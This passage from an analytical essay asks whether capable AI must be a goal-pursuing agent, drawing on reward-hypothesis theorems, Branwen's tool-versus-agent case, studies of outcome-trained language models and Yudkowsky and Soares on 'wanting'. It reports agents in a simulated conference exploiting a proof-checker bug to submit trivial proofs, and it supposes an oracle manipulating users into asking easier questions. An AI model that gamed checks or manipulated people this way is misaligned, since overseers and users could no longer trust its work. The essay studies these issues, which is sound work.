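Some researchers make claims much stronger than the reduction. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum over time of a single numerical signal, called reward, that the system receives. John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) point out that if Sutton and McCarthy were both right, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI. They add in a footnote that it might also be necessary, since a system that could achieve every goal would have to maximise reward at least implicitly.

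Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned a similar idea into a formula. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure of a policy π is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu},$$

where μ runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward stays within a fixed bound, V is the total reward that π can expect to earn there, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ. An environment with a ten-bit program counts twice as much as one with an eleven-bit program. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), the highest score goes to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed, but the measure is purely theoretical and nobody can apply it directly to a real system.

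*A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* builds goals into its definition because, without an objective, an agent's intelligence would have no observable consequences. But a system that answers questions correctly seems to have observable consequences, namely its answers. The formula gives such a system some credit, because the environments include quizzes that reward correct answers. But a system that can only answer quizzes will score poorly wherever reward depends on getting things done. So the formula ranks agents above predictors because Legg and Hutter decided to count getting things done. That decision is reasonable, but it can't be evidence that a predictor would be bad at science or mathematics.

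In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose a partly empirical hypothesis that a simple reward in a rich environment is enough to produce perception, language, social intelligence and other abilities, because a system needs them to earn the reward. For example, a squirrel rewarded only for minimising hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about the location. They accept that developers can also produce almost any behaviour by rewarding it directly, such as by rewarding grammatical sentences, but they consider this uninteresting.

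"Reward Is Enough" argues that almost any reward could produce general intelligence. An agent that gets one point for each round pebble it collects would benefit from learning about tides, persuading people to help, inventing better tools and perhaps founding a pebble-collecting company. The paper's best real example is AlphaZero, whose reward was zero until the end of a game and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames in Go as separate problems. AlphaZero learned all of them from that one signal, and the same algorithm learned a different set of skills when it trained on chess.

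TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the hypothesis so vague that it is almost meaningless, and says Silver and colleagues support it by repeating it. This criticism seems unfair to the AlphaZero example but fair to the paper as a whole. Go has fixed rules and a perfect measure of success, and most of the other examples are stories about how a squirrel or a kitchen robot *could* benefit from an ability. Silver and colleagues do not guarantee how much experience a learner would need, and they admit that one can construct environments in which learning fails.

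Their argument against the alternatives bears more directly on tools. They write that prediction alone can't be enough for goal-oriented intelligence because it gives no principle for choosing actions. Supervised learning from human data can't be enough for a system that must pursue non-human goals in non-human environments. Data collected in advance helps only with problems somebody has already largely solved. For example, no collection of videos of squirrels gathering nuts is likely to show how to build a nut harvester.

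The point about prediction is true but doesn't count against Karnofsky's proposal, since he wanted people to choose the actions. The point about data is more serious. If people have never written down good answers to hard questions, a system may have to find them by trial and error, which is what reinforcement learning is for. But this point concerns how a system acquires its knowledge. A system could discover a harvester design through millions of simulated trials and afterwards only display the drawings.

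### Goals that one number cannot express

Whether rewards can express every goal is partly a mathematical question. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study the standard kind of reward, which depends on the current situation, the action and sometimes the result, but not on anything earlier. They prove that there are simple tasks that no reward of this kind can express.

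A version of one of their examples has a robot pass through two rooms and press either a red or a green button in each. The task is to press each colour once, in either order. Let r₁ and r₂ be the rewards in the two rooms, and let M be the highest total that any plan can earn. If both correct plans are optimal, then

$$r_1(\text{red}) + r_2(\text{green}) = r_1(\text{green}) + r_2(\text{red}) = M.$$

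The four rewards therefore add up to 2M. The same four rewards make up the totals for the two wrong plans, red twice and green twice. Those two totals must also add up to 2M, and neither can be more than M, so each is exactly M. Any reward that makes both correct plans optimal therefore makes the wrong plans optimal too. The same is true of a task such as "always move in the same direction" on a grid.

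Abel and colleagues found such cases in nearly every setting they tested. They drew random tasks, 200 at a time, mostly for environments with four states and three actions, and reward usually could not express at least one of them. They also found an efficient algorithm that constructs a suitable reward whenever one exists. The robot's case is easy to fix, because an ordinary reward works if the robot's situation includes a record of which button it pressed first. The result therefore limits rewards without memory more than it limits rewards in general.

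Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly what the reward hypothesis requires. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles between histories, and show that an ordinary reward can express the goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

- **Completeness.** For any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity.** Preferences never run in a circle.
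- **Independence.** If A is better than B, then a gamble between A and C is better than the same gamble between B and C.
- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory. They are sufficient if the reward may depend on the whole history, because a designer can then set each step's reward to the amount by which that step raised the utility. The fifth is needed if the reward depends only on the latest step, and the two-button task violates it.

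Ordinary goals can break the other axioms. Suppose a taxi company wants the highest average profit, provided that average safety doesn't fall below zero. (The numbers come from Bowling and colleagues; the taxi company is only for illustration.)

| Plan | Average profit | Average safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 1 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 1 |
| Coin toss between A and C | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Coin toss between B and C | 0.5 | 0 |

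The company prefers A to B, because B breaks the safety rule. But it prefers the coin toss between B and C to the one between A and C, because both tosses are safe enough and the one with B is more profitable. This violates independence, so no single reward can express the company's goal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) also questions completeness. A person may have no common scale for happiness and justice, or for a walk on the beach and breakfast, but a reward function forces a comparison anyway. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives exact conditions for when a reward can express tasks from three further classes: those with several objectives, those that depend on risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what a system could do as well as what it does.

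Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object to representing reward as a single number. A weighted sum can miss good compromises. For example, three designs might score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on speed and safety. With any weights that add up to one, the compromise gets 4 and one of the extreme designs gets at least 5, so the compromise never wins. A single number also can't represent a strict priority, such as a rule that any gain in safety, however small, outweighs any gain in speed.

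Developers often combine objectives anyway. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains a system that searches for information, and one version of its reward is the score for the final answer plus 0.25 times a score for retrieving useful documents. Both scores run from 0 to 1, so a perfect answer always earns more than a worthless one. But an answer that scores 0.6 after perfect retrieval earns 0.85, while one that scores 0.8 after none earns only 0.8. Whether that is a flaw depends on what the developers want, but the fixed weight applies the same tradeoff to every case.

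These results refute the reward hypothesis as a claim about all conceivable goals, but they do much less to settle whether capable systems must be agents. Vamplew and colleagues want to replace the single reward with several, but a system that balances several goals is still pursuing goals. Bowling and colleagues' theorem starts from preferences that somebody already has and shows when a reward can express them. It would hold even if the most capable systems had no preferences.

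### Sutton and Patel on prediction

Sutton goes further than his hypothesis. In 2025 he and David Silver announced an "Era of Experience", in which AI systems would learn mainly from their own interaction with the world instead of from human data. In *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from the same year, he told Patel that a learner's life is a stream of sensations, actions and rewards, and that intelligence consists in changing the actions to get more reward. In his view, knowledge consists of predictions about what will come next in the stream, so the learner can keep testing it against what happens.

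Language models fail this standard, in Sutton's view, because "having a goal is the essence of intelligence" and they don't have one. Patel suggested their goal was to predict the next token. Sutton replied that this doesn't count as a goal, because a system that only predicts incoming tokens has no effect on them or on anything else. He also argued that a model has no way to tell whether what it says in a conversation is right. It may describe how a person is likely to respond, but it doesn't learn from the surprise if the person responds differently.

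Patel mainly objected that developers can add goals later. He said that a model that won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad seemed to have the goal of getting problems right. Sutton partly agreed. He said that mathematics is more like planning and that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but that it has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world from experience. In his later essay, Patel argued that learning by imitation and learning from reward are continuous, and that the first prepares a model for the second. He gave the example of AlphaGo, which started with human games and still reached superhuman play, although AlphaZero, which started with none, was the better player.

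So far, Patel seems to be right about how to build capable systems, since pretraining followed by rewards has worked well. But the dispute about goals is largely separate, and there Sutton seems right that pretraining gives a model no reason to influence the text it predicts. Butlin and MacDermott et al. reach the same conclusion with different arguments.

Under Sutton's definition, intelligence requires a goal, so a system that only predicted could not be intelligent, however many theorems or drug designs it produced on request. People who want to use AI as a tool could accept this, since they need a system that is capable enough and has no goals, whether or not it counts as intelligent. Sutton agrees that a system trained only to predict text has no goals, but he denies that it could become capable enough. That is a prediction about capability, which no definition can establish.

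### Reward as a training signal

Even if the reward hypothesis were true without exception and developers trained every capable system by reinforcement, the resulting systems wouldn't necessarily pursue reward. Abel and colleagues distinguish between using a reward to define a task and using it to guide the learner so that the task is easier to learn. A reward can serve either purpose without the learner wanting it.

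DQN uses the reward R only during training, in the rule that updates its estimates. It chooses moves by comparing those estimates, so it would play exactly as before if someone disconnected the reward signal after training. Alex Turner builds a general argument on this fact in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that those computations need not represent reward or aim at it.

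Vamplew and colleagues point out that natural selection optimises for reproduction, but the animals it produced seek food, water, sex and the warmth of company, and need not represent reproduction as a goal. This supports Turner, because selecting for one thing produced creatures that want other things. It gives less support to the hope that training will produce no goals at all, since the animals do want things.

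Reinforcement learning theory can't fill this gap because it specifies so little about the learner. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* observes that the field has a standard mathematical model of an environment but none of an agent. Silver and colleagues likewise say that their hypothesis leaves the nature of the agent open.

Suppose a warehouse robot earns a reward whenever a sensor detects a parcel on the right shelf. Training might produce a policy that follows a fixed route, one that works out how to get parcels onto the shelf, or one that works out how to set off the sensor. In an unchanging warehouse, all three could earn the same reward. They would behave differently only if somebody moved the shelf, or left the sensor where the robot could trigger it with something other than a parcel. A defender of the original argument can reply that real problems are never so static, and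 that on a hard enough task the fixed route would fail and only the two policies that plan would remain. That may be true, but the reason would be the difficulty of the task and the inefficiency of solving it by habit, not the fact that the task can be written as a reward.

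## Do systems that act outperform systems that only answer?

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues against tools mainly on performance. Its economic argument is that agents will be better at getting things done, so people will choose them. Its second, bolder argument is that agents will also be better at prediction and reasoning, so even someone who wants only answers should prefer one. If only the economic argument were right, a cautious developer could keep its best system as a tool and accept a commercial disadvantage, but if the second is also right, that tool will be less intelligent than an agent as well.

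Branwen uses "agent" to mean an AI that learns by reinforcement and acts without a person's approval, and he uses "tool" in much the same sense as Karnofsky. His definition of an agent covers how a system is trained and deployed, but leaves open whether it pursues goals. He considers reinforcement learning the least bad way to learn how to control something complex, though he also writes that "RL is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch".

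### The cost of waiting for people

The economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process gains when one part of it speeds up. If a part takes a fraction p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the whole process becomes S times as fast, where

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

Branwen gives the example of automated trading in which a human overseer causes half the delay in each decision. Making the program ten times as fast would make the whole process only 1.8 times as fast, and even an infinitely fast program could at most double its speed.

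A firm gains more from removing human review as its AI improves. Suppose a job takes five hours of computing and five hours of human review. Dropping the review makes the job twice as fast. If better AI later cuts the computing to half an hour, dropping the review makes the job eleven times as fast, because it takes half an hour instead of five and a half. Branwen argues that a firm might then accept an AI that is worse in other ways, as long as nobody has to supervise it.

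People may also stop being useful as supervisors. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Branwen, players increasingly won by exploiting their human opponents' mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

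Software development now provides a test of the argument. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analysed 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding assistants and software agents both raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry over into software output. With agents, code review was the bottleneck. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, a French news article on a study of coding agents, reports that review times rose 49% and review requests nearly doubled.

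Suppose a change used to take six hours to write and two to review, and an agent cuts the writing to one hour. The whole job would be 2.7 times as fast if reviewing still took two hours, but only about twice as fast if reviewing took 49% longer.

These findings support Branwen's prediction that people would become the bottleneck, but they also show a weakness in applying Amdahl's law, which counts review only as delay. If reviewers send back a larger share of changes once agents write the code, they are probably catching real faults, and a firm that removed the reviewers would ship those faults to its customers. The law also limits only how quickly a single job can be finished. A firm can hire more reviewers and run more jobs in parallel, though at a cost. Some work also needs little human checking. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, mentions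 an AI run that produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, many in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A mathematician still has to check that the formal statement is the intended one, but that takes much less time than reading the proof.

The economic argument is about whether to let systems act without human approval, which is a deployment decision. A trading program that follows fixed rules avoids the delay of waiting for a human just as well as one that plans. Competitive pressure alone is therefore a reason to remove human supervision, but not to build systems that pursue goals rather than act from habit.

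One of Branwen's examples is closer to goal pursuit. YouTube used to recommend videos by predicting what a viewer would watch next, then switched to reinforcement learning. The work's lead author said in 2019 that the change was YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years, because the new system accounted for the later effects of its recommendations. The recommender is still a tool by Karnofsky's definition, since it displays options and a person clicks. A rule that people must carry out every action would therefore not have excluded it, even though its training favours displays that lead viewers to do certain things later.

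### Choosing what to compute and what to learn from

The argument about intelligence depends on a very broad idea of action. Branwen finds useful choices at every level of a neural network's construction and use:

- Within a single computation, a network can concentrate on the most relevant parts of its input, a technique called attention. It can also spend more steps on harder inputs. (Designers charge it a small cost per step, since otherwise it would use as many as it could every time.)
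- During training, a second program can choose how far to adjust the parameters and which examples to use next.
- When the data is lopsided, a learner can ask for more of what it lacks. A classifier that has seen 99 dogs and one cat needs more cats.
- In designing the network, a search program can choose the number and type of layers.
- In an outside environment, a system can run experiments, play games or move a robot arm, and learn from the results.

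Most of these techniques do improve performance, and attention is now standard in language models. But at the first four levels, an "action" is little more than a calculation whose result affects a later calculation. If AlexNet had used attention, it would have computed a weight for each part of a photograph, using parameters that ordinary supervised training could have set. It would still only have labeled photographs. In network design, the search program may learn from rewards, but the network it produces can be a plain classifier.

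Branwen answers that there are only layers, with no sharp boundary between an algorithm and its environment, and that an algorithm can do more if it can model and control more layers. This seems right about performance, but the argument about instrumental goals applies only to systems that select outputs for their effects on the outermost layer, the world. For example, money or staying switched on would not help a program that controls only a learning rate.

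He also concedes that the extra choices make a system harder to build and can require much more computation in training, and that the additional parts use up data of their own. He expects the gains to outweigh these drawbacks as hardware and datasets grow.

### The superset proof

Branwen also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents can always match tools. An agent can turn itself into a tool by doing nothing except communicate. Where acting doesn't help, it performs as well as the tool, and where acting helps, it can perform better. In symbols, if every policy available to a tool is also available to an agent, and V(π) is the performance of policy π, then

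$$\max_{\pi \in \text{agent policies}} V(\pi) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi \in \text{tool policies}} V(\pi).$$

The inequality holds for any set and any subset of it. But it compares the best possible policies, and training may not find those. Branwen therefore adds two assumptions: the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, and its horizon is long enough for the gains from exploring to exceed the losses.

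The second assumption can easily fail. Suppose a system answers 90% of questions correctly from memory, but could consult an unfamiliar database instead. There is a 20% chance that the database is always right and an 80% chance that it is right only half the time. Ten trial questions are almost always enough to tell which is true. During the trial, the system can expect 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6 correct answers, compared with 9 from memory. Afterwards it can expect to gain 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 correct answers per question, so it needs another 150 questions to make up the loss. If it faces only 100 questions, it will do better without access to the database. An ideal agent that knew these odds would ignore the database and do as well as the tool, but an agent that still has to learn whether exploring is worthwhile might try the database and do worse.

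The proof also assumes that V measures what people want. Extra actions can give a system more ways to score well without doing the job. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. (Some of the agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott.) A system that could only submit proofs of the original statements would have scored lower but been no less useful.

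A third problem is that the proof compares an agent with a tool working alone, whereas Karnofsky proposed a tool used by a person, who can act. If the tool recommends consulting the database and the person does so, the two together carry out the same policy as an agent would, only more slowly. Some tasks are too fast for this, such as controlling a robot arm that needs a hundred instructions a second. But where people can carry out the steps and have enough time, the agent's larger set of options gives it no advantage over the pair. Much of the superset proof therefore reduces to Amdahl's law, since the slow human steps limit the pair's overall speed.

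Even if every assumption holds, the proof leaves open the possibility that agents and tools are equally intelligent, as Branwen himself says. To show that acting makes a system better at finding answers, he needs evidence of an actual gain.

### Ten questions instead of a thousand

The clearest evidence comes from active learning, in which the learner chooses the examples it gets labels for. Suppose engineers want to know the load at which a certain kind of bracket breaks. They know it lies somewhere between 0 and 1,000 kilograms, and they want to locate it to within one kilogram. If they decide on all the tests in advance, they need about 1,000 evenly spaced loads. Alternatively, they can test 500 kilograms first. If the bracket breaks, they test 250 next, and if it holds, 750. Each test halves the remaining range, so after ten tests the range is

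$$\frac{1000}{2^{10}} \approx 0.98 \text{ kilograms}.$$

To locate the threshold to one part in a million, a learner would need about a million evenly spaced tests but only 20 adaptive ones. In general, for a precision of ε, adaptive testing reduces the number of tests from around 1/ε to around log₂(1/ε). Branwen takes this result from a 2010 survey by Settles, which also covers a more general setting where the number falls from order d/ε to order d log(1/ε), with d measuring the complexity of the rules the learner considers.

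The gain comes from avoiding tests with predictable results. If all thresholds are equally likely, the test at 500 kilograms has a 50% chance of breaking the bracket and provides one bit of information. A first test at 10 kilograms has a 99% chance of leaving the bracket intact and provides about 0.08 bits.

Unreliable tests reduce the advantage. If one test in ten gives the wrong result, the chance that all ten are right is only 35%, and a single error permanently confines the search to the wrong half. Repeating each test five times and using the majority result raises the chance of success to 92%. That takes 50 tests, which is still far fewer than 1,000.

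So Branwen is right that a learner that chooses its own data can be far more efficient. But the halving rule just tests the middle of the remaining range, keeps the half that contains the threshold, and repeats. Each test depends on earlier results, but the rule pursues no goal in the world. It would still select a 500-kilogram load if heavy loads began to crack the laboratory floor, and it includes no step for finding another laboratory if this one closed. A person can even run every test while the program only displays the next load, which makes it a tool in Karnofsky's sense. Choosing data or computation well is therefore not the kind of agency that worries people, and its benefits are not evidence that the best learners will have reasons to resist shutdown or gather resources.

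A defender of Branwen could reply that brackets are too easy, because a simple formula picks the best test. Nobody has such a formula for finding a new drug. A system that chose those experiments well would have to predict what each one would reveal, plan several steps ahead and weigh the costs. The extreme case is the "knowledge-seeking" agent that Genewein and colleagues discuss, which takes the actions it expects will most reduce its uncertainty about its environment. It applies the principle behind the halving rule to its whole environment, and it is fully an agent because it selects actions for their effects. Genewein and colleagues expect such an agent to avoid irreversible changes and to favour cooperation. It would presumably also have a use for more instruments and computers. A system that plans experiments on one assigned question falls somewhere between the halving rule and this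 agent, and active learning theory doesn't establish how close it is to either.

Like Silver and colleagues, Branwen argues that existing data may not contain what a system needs to learn. If a robot arm moves at random, it will hardly ever grip anything, so a record of random movements contains almost no successes to learn from. A learner that repeatedly tries and improves its best attempt so far can make progress. AlphaGo likewise needed to play against itself to get beyond the human games it started from. These are advantages of trial and reward *during training*, and researchers have recently measured their size for language models.

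### What outcome training adds to a language model

A model trained on outcomes usually solves more problems than the pretrained model it started from. It may have learned to solve new problems, or it may only have become more reliable on those it could already solve occasionally. Researchers try to distinguish the two by giving both models many tries. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

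$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

At p = 1%, a single try nearly always fails, but 256 tries succeed 92% of the time.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared pretrained models with outcome-trained versions of them on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In one training run, success on a single try rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, but the share of problems the model could solve within 256 tries fell. On a mathematics benchmark called Minerva, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems within 128 tries than its outcome-trained version did. To rule out lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. In one set, the pretrained model had produced at least one sound argument for 24 of the 25 problems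 it solved. The pretrained models also gave fairly high probability to the solutions that the trained models produced. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training made existing solutions more likely and added no fundamentally new ones.

Training can easily raise a model's success rate on a single try while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many tries. Suppose a model solves problem A on 50% of tries and problem B on 2%. After training, it solves A on 95% of tries and never solves B. Its average single-try success rate rises from 26% to 47.5%, but given 256 tries at each problem, it used to solve both almost every time and now solves only A.

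Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, explains how a model can lose its ability to solve problem B during training. A common method samples a small group of attempts at each problem and makes the better ones more likely. If the model succeeds on 1% of tries, 92.3% of groups of eight contain no success. All eight attempts then get the same reward, so the group provides almost no guidance, while training on other problems keeps changing the model's parameters. The rare solution can disappear before it is reinforced. Zhou tried a modified method that keeps the model close to its pretrained behaviour on such problems. It beat ordinary outcome training both when the model had one try and when it had many. The narrowing therefore looks like a flaw in current methods rather than an unavoidable result of learning from reward.

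Other experiments contradict the stronger claim that outcome training never adds anything. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, invented a family of programming puzzles in a new notation, so that no model could have seen solutions. Their pretrained model solved none of the test puzzles in 128 tries. Rewarding only complete solutions failed because the model produced none. They then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and later switched to rewarding complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly, and the model eventually solved the whole family. In related experiments, trained models handled harder versions of familiar problems and new combinations of skills, but did much worse when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

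Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, reconcile many of these results by controlling all of a small model's training data. They pretrained the model on arithmetic problems with two to ten operations. Outcome training on such problems didn't increase the number it could solve within 128 tries. But training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve only occasionally, produced gains of up to 42%, and these extended to problems with 15 to 20. Pretraining still had to include some relevant examples. Outcome training carried the skill over to a particular kind of story problem when that kind made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not when it made up 0.1% or none.

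The most direct comparison between learning by acting and learning from examples is in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave a language model a search tool and trained two copies on the same 200 questions. One copy imitated expert demonstrations, and the other learned from rewards for correct answers. For each kind of question, the table shows how many of 100 test questions each model solved at least once in 64 tries.

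| Questions | Pretrained and instruction-tuned model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two searches, the second depending on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

The last row covers questions such as the nationality of a film's director, where the system has to identify the director before it can search for the nationality. The reinforcement learner solved five of these questions that the starting model missed and missed one that the starting model solved, a difference small enough to be luck. The difference between the two training methods is less likely to be luck, because the reinforcement learner solved nine questions that the imitator missed and missed only one that the imitator solved.

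In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on tasks that take many turns. The trained models outperformed the originals at every number of tries, yet their individual steps were no better. From the same position, the trained model chose the better next step in only 46.8% of cases in a programming task and 42.8% in a game about crossing a frozen lake. But right after a mistake, it chose the better step in 67.3% and 65.7% of cases. Starting from the same mistakes, it finished the programming task 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the original model. The advantage shrank when the models had few turns, and on some tasks it reversed.

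This fits Barto and Dietterich's steering example, in which a learner that only copies a good driver never sees how to get back onto the road. It also gives Branwen's thesis limited support. Trial and reward can teach a language model things that a fixed set of demonstrations does not, especially how to handle steps that depend on earlier results, but this training works best for abilities just beyond those the model gained in pretraining. People can still use a model trained this way purely as a tool.

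### The pressure towards autonomy

Genewein and colleagues consider whether artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at roughly human level across most intellectual work, has to be an agent. They think high ability could in theory be separated from agency. Their examples include "oracles" that answer questions without goals of their own, and systems that explain observations without acting on them. AI may therefore not strictly need agency to outperform people. This concession is somewhat more persuasive because Legg and Hutter co-wrote the report, and their own measure of intelligence ranks agents above predictors.

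But they also expect the systems with the most impact to be fully autonomous agents, for much the same reason as Branwen. Human feedback is slow and expensive, in training and later oversight, so developers have an incentive to use less of it. They add that a system that only answers questions can still affect the world, which persists between answers. If its goal is to minimise future prediction errors, it has an incentive to make the world more predictable or to manipulate its users into asking easier questions.

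People can resist the pressure towards autonomy. Branwen accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, and Genewein and colleagues consider deliberate limits on AI development plausible, although competition between companies and countries works against them. Software firms already face this pressure, but those Chen and Stratton studied still reviewed their agents' code, even though this reduced the gain.

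## Does solving long and difficult tasks require pursuing goals?

Branwen's arguments are about which systems people would choose to build. A separate argument is that some tasks are so long and full of surprises that only a system pursuing a goal could finish them. If that is right, a developer who built only tools would have to do without the hardest cures and inventions, even if its customers were willing to wait.

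The argument's main defenders are Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute that Karnofsky criticised in 2012, and Nate Soares, who later ran it under its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky debated it in long written conversations, with the AI researcher Richard Ngo as the sceptic. Soares gave a short version in 2023 in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, and he and Yudkowsky repeated it in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has three premises:

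1. Long tasks in the real world run into obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. Finishing them therefore requires getting back on course, again and again, towards the same result.
3. Anything that reliably gets back on course behaves as if it wants the result.

In the book's online *Resources for Chapter 3*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that by "wants" they mean only that an AI reliably steers towards certain outcomes, whether or not it has anything like human feelings. A chess program that wins however its opponent plays already wants checkmate in this sense. Soares concluded that an AI that mastered long tasks without becoming more wantlike would be "a contradiction—or at least an extreme surprise". He added that the AI need not want what its developers trained it to achieve.

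Correcting errors can greatly improve the chance of completing a long task. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each step fails 1% of the time, and any uncorrected failure ruins the task. Without correction, the chance of success is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the system repairs nine failures in ten, only 0.1% of steps remain uncorrected, and the chance rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. A task of 1,000 steps would succeed about once in 23,000 attempts without correction and about 37% of the time with the same repair rate. To reach 90%, the system would have to repair 99 failures in 100.

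The arithmetic doesn't show that the repairs require anything like wanting. A program that downloads a file detects missing pieces and requests them again because its programmers knew how downloads fail and wrote a rule for it. The argument depends on failures that nobody has written a rule for.

### Following rules and reading maps

Soares thinks that rules written in advance can't cover every situation, because the world is too large to plan for. Suppose a biologist runs 30 experiments, each with two possible results, and chooses each experiment based on all the results so far. A complete plan would have 2³⁰ branches, more than a billion. A biologist who understands the problem has to think only about the 30 results she actually gets. Some of those results might also call for a new theory, which nobody could have written into the plan.

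In *The Road to Wanting*, another of the book's online pages, Yudkowsky and Soares compare how simple systems deal with trouble. A thermostat whose thermometer sticks at 67°F will run the heater forever. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre watched a digger wasp drag a cricket to her burrow and go inside to check it. He moved the cricket a few inches away forty times, and each time she dragged it back and checked the burrow again. In another colony of the same species, a wasp seemed to catch on after two or three rounds and took the cricket straight in. A beaver that finds its twigs rotten can probably learn to avoid similar-looking twigs. Likewise, a driver who has learned the street map can plan new journeys instead of being limited to one memorised list of turns. Yudkowsky and Soares think evolution kept producing animals that act as if they want things because general strategies overcame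 more kinds of obstacle, and that even a little planning was useful long before human intelligence.

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* gives some evidence that long tasks don't always require pursuing goals. It notes that it was far easier for evolution to give squirrels an instinct for hoarding nuts than to produce a squirrel that schemes to pass on its genes. Selecting for a result often produces habits, and the squirrel's habit is enough as long as winters keep following the same pattern.

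The dispute is largely about how hard a task has to be before habits fail, and the argument is vague on this point. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that an AI with better intuitions about drugs than people might cure Alzheimer's disease without much persistence. They think curing cancer is more likely to require a driven system, and they are fairly confident that curing ageing would. Those guesses are reasonable, but they leave the argument compatible with almost anything AI might achieve short of curing ageing.

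### Theorems and experiments

Ngo first objected that some very hard problems involve no surprises from the world. He imagined training an AI to prove theorems, perhaps by having one system set problems for another, and expected it could far surpass people without any goals about real-world outcomes.

Yudkowsky replied that human mathematics is full of goals, because people prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. A system built on pattern recognition like GPT-3's would need an outer search program, like AlphaZero's, to direct it. But he granted that such a system might prove theorems at a superhuman level without being agentic. He thought that a "shallow" system, with a huge store of memorised proof patterns and a deep search, might prove the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory.

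He denied that this would tell us much about science. A scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and devise experiments to distinguish between them, which means choosing actions for their consequences. He accepted that an AI that only analysed data from a particle collider it had neither built nor run would be an intermediate case, less dangerous than an active experimenter. Ngo thought influence on the world was a matter of degree, and that good science takes much less of it than running a company.

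This stemmed from a disagreement about whether a system can learn some skills without gaining others. Yudkowsky compared the problem to building a system that drives red cars well but cannot drive blue ones. A system trained only on red cars could drive blue ones too, because the skill is the same. He noted that natural selection rewarded our ancestors for chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, and the resulting brains went on to build nuclear power stations. Ngo replied that human ambition comes from drives that evolved for separate reasons, in creatures that constantly had to survive, and that a network trained on mathematics would be under no such pressure. He saw GPT-3 as evidence for his side because it could reason a little while hardly acting like an agent. Yudkowsky regarded it as a mass of memorised shallow patterns and doubted that more layers would be enough to produce general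 intelligence.

The comparison with cars seems too strong, because a car's color makes no difference to driving it, whereas proving theorems differs from dealing with people in many ways. Zhang and colleagues found that a skill carried over only to kinds of problem already present in pretraining, which suggests that skills transfer less automatically than Yudkowsky assumed, at least in small models. But large language models are pretrained on a great deal of text about persuading and deceiving people, so skills learned from proofs may still carry over to dealing with people.

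### A planner that only writes plans

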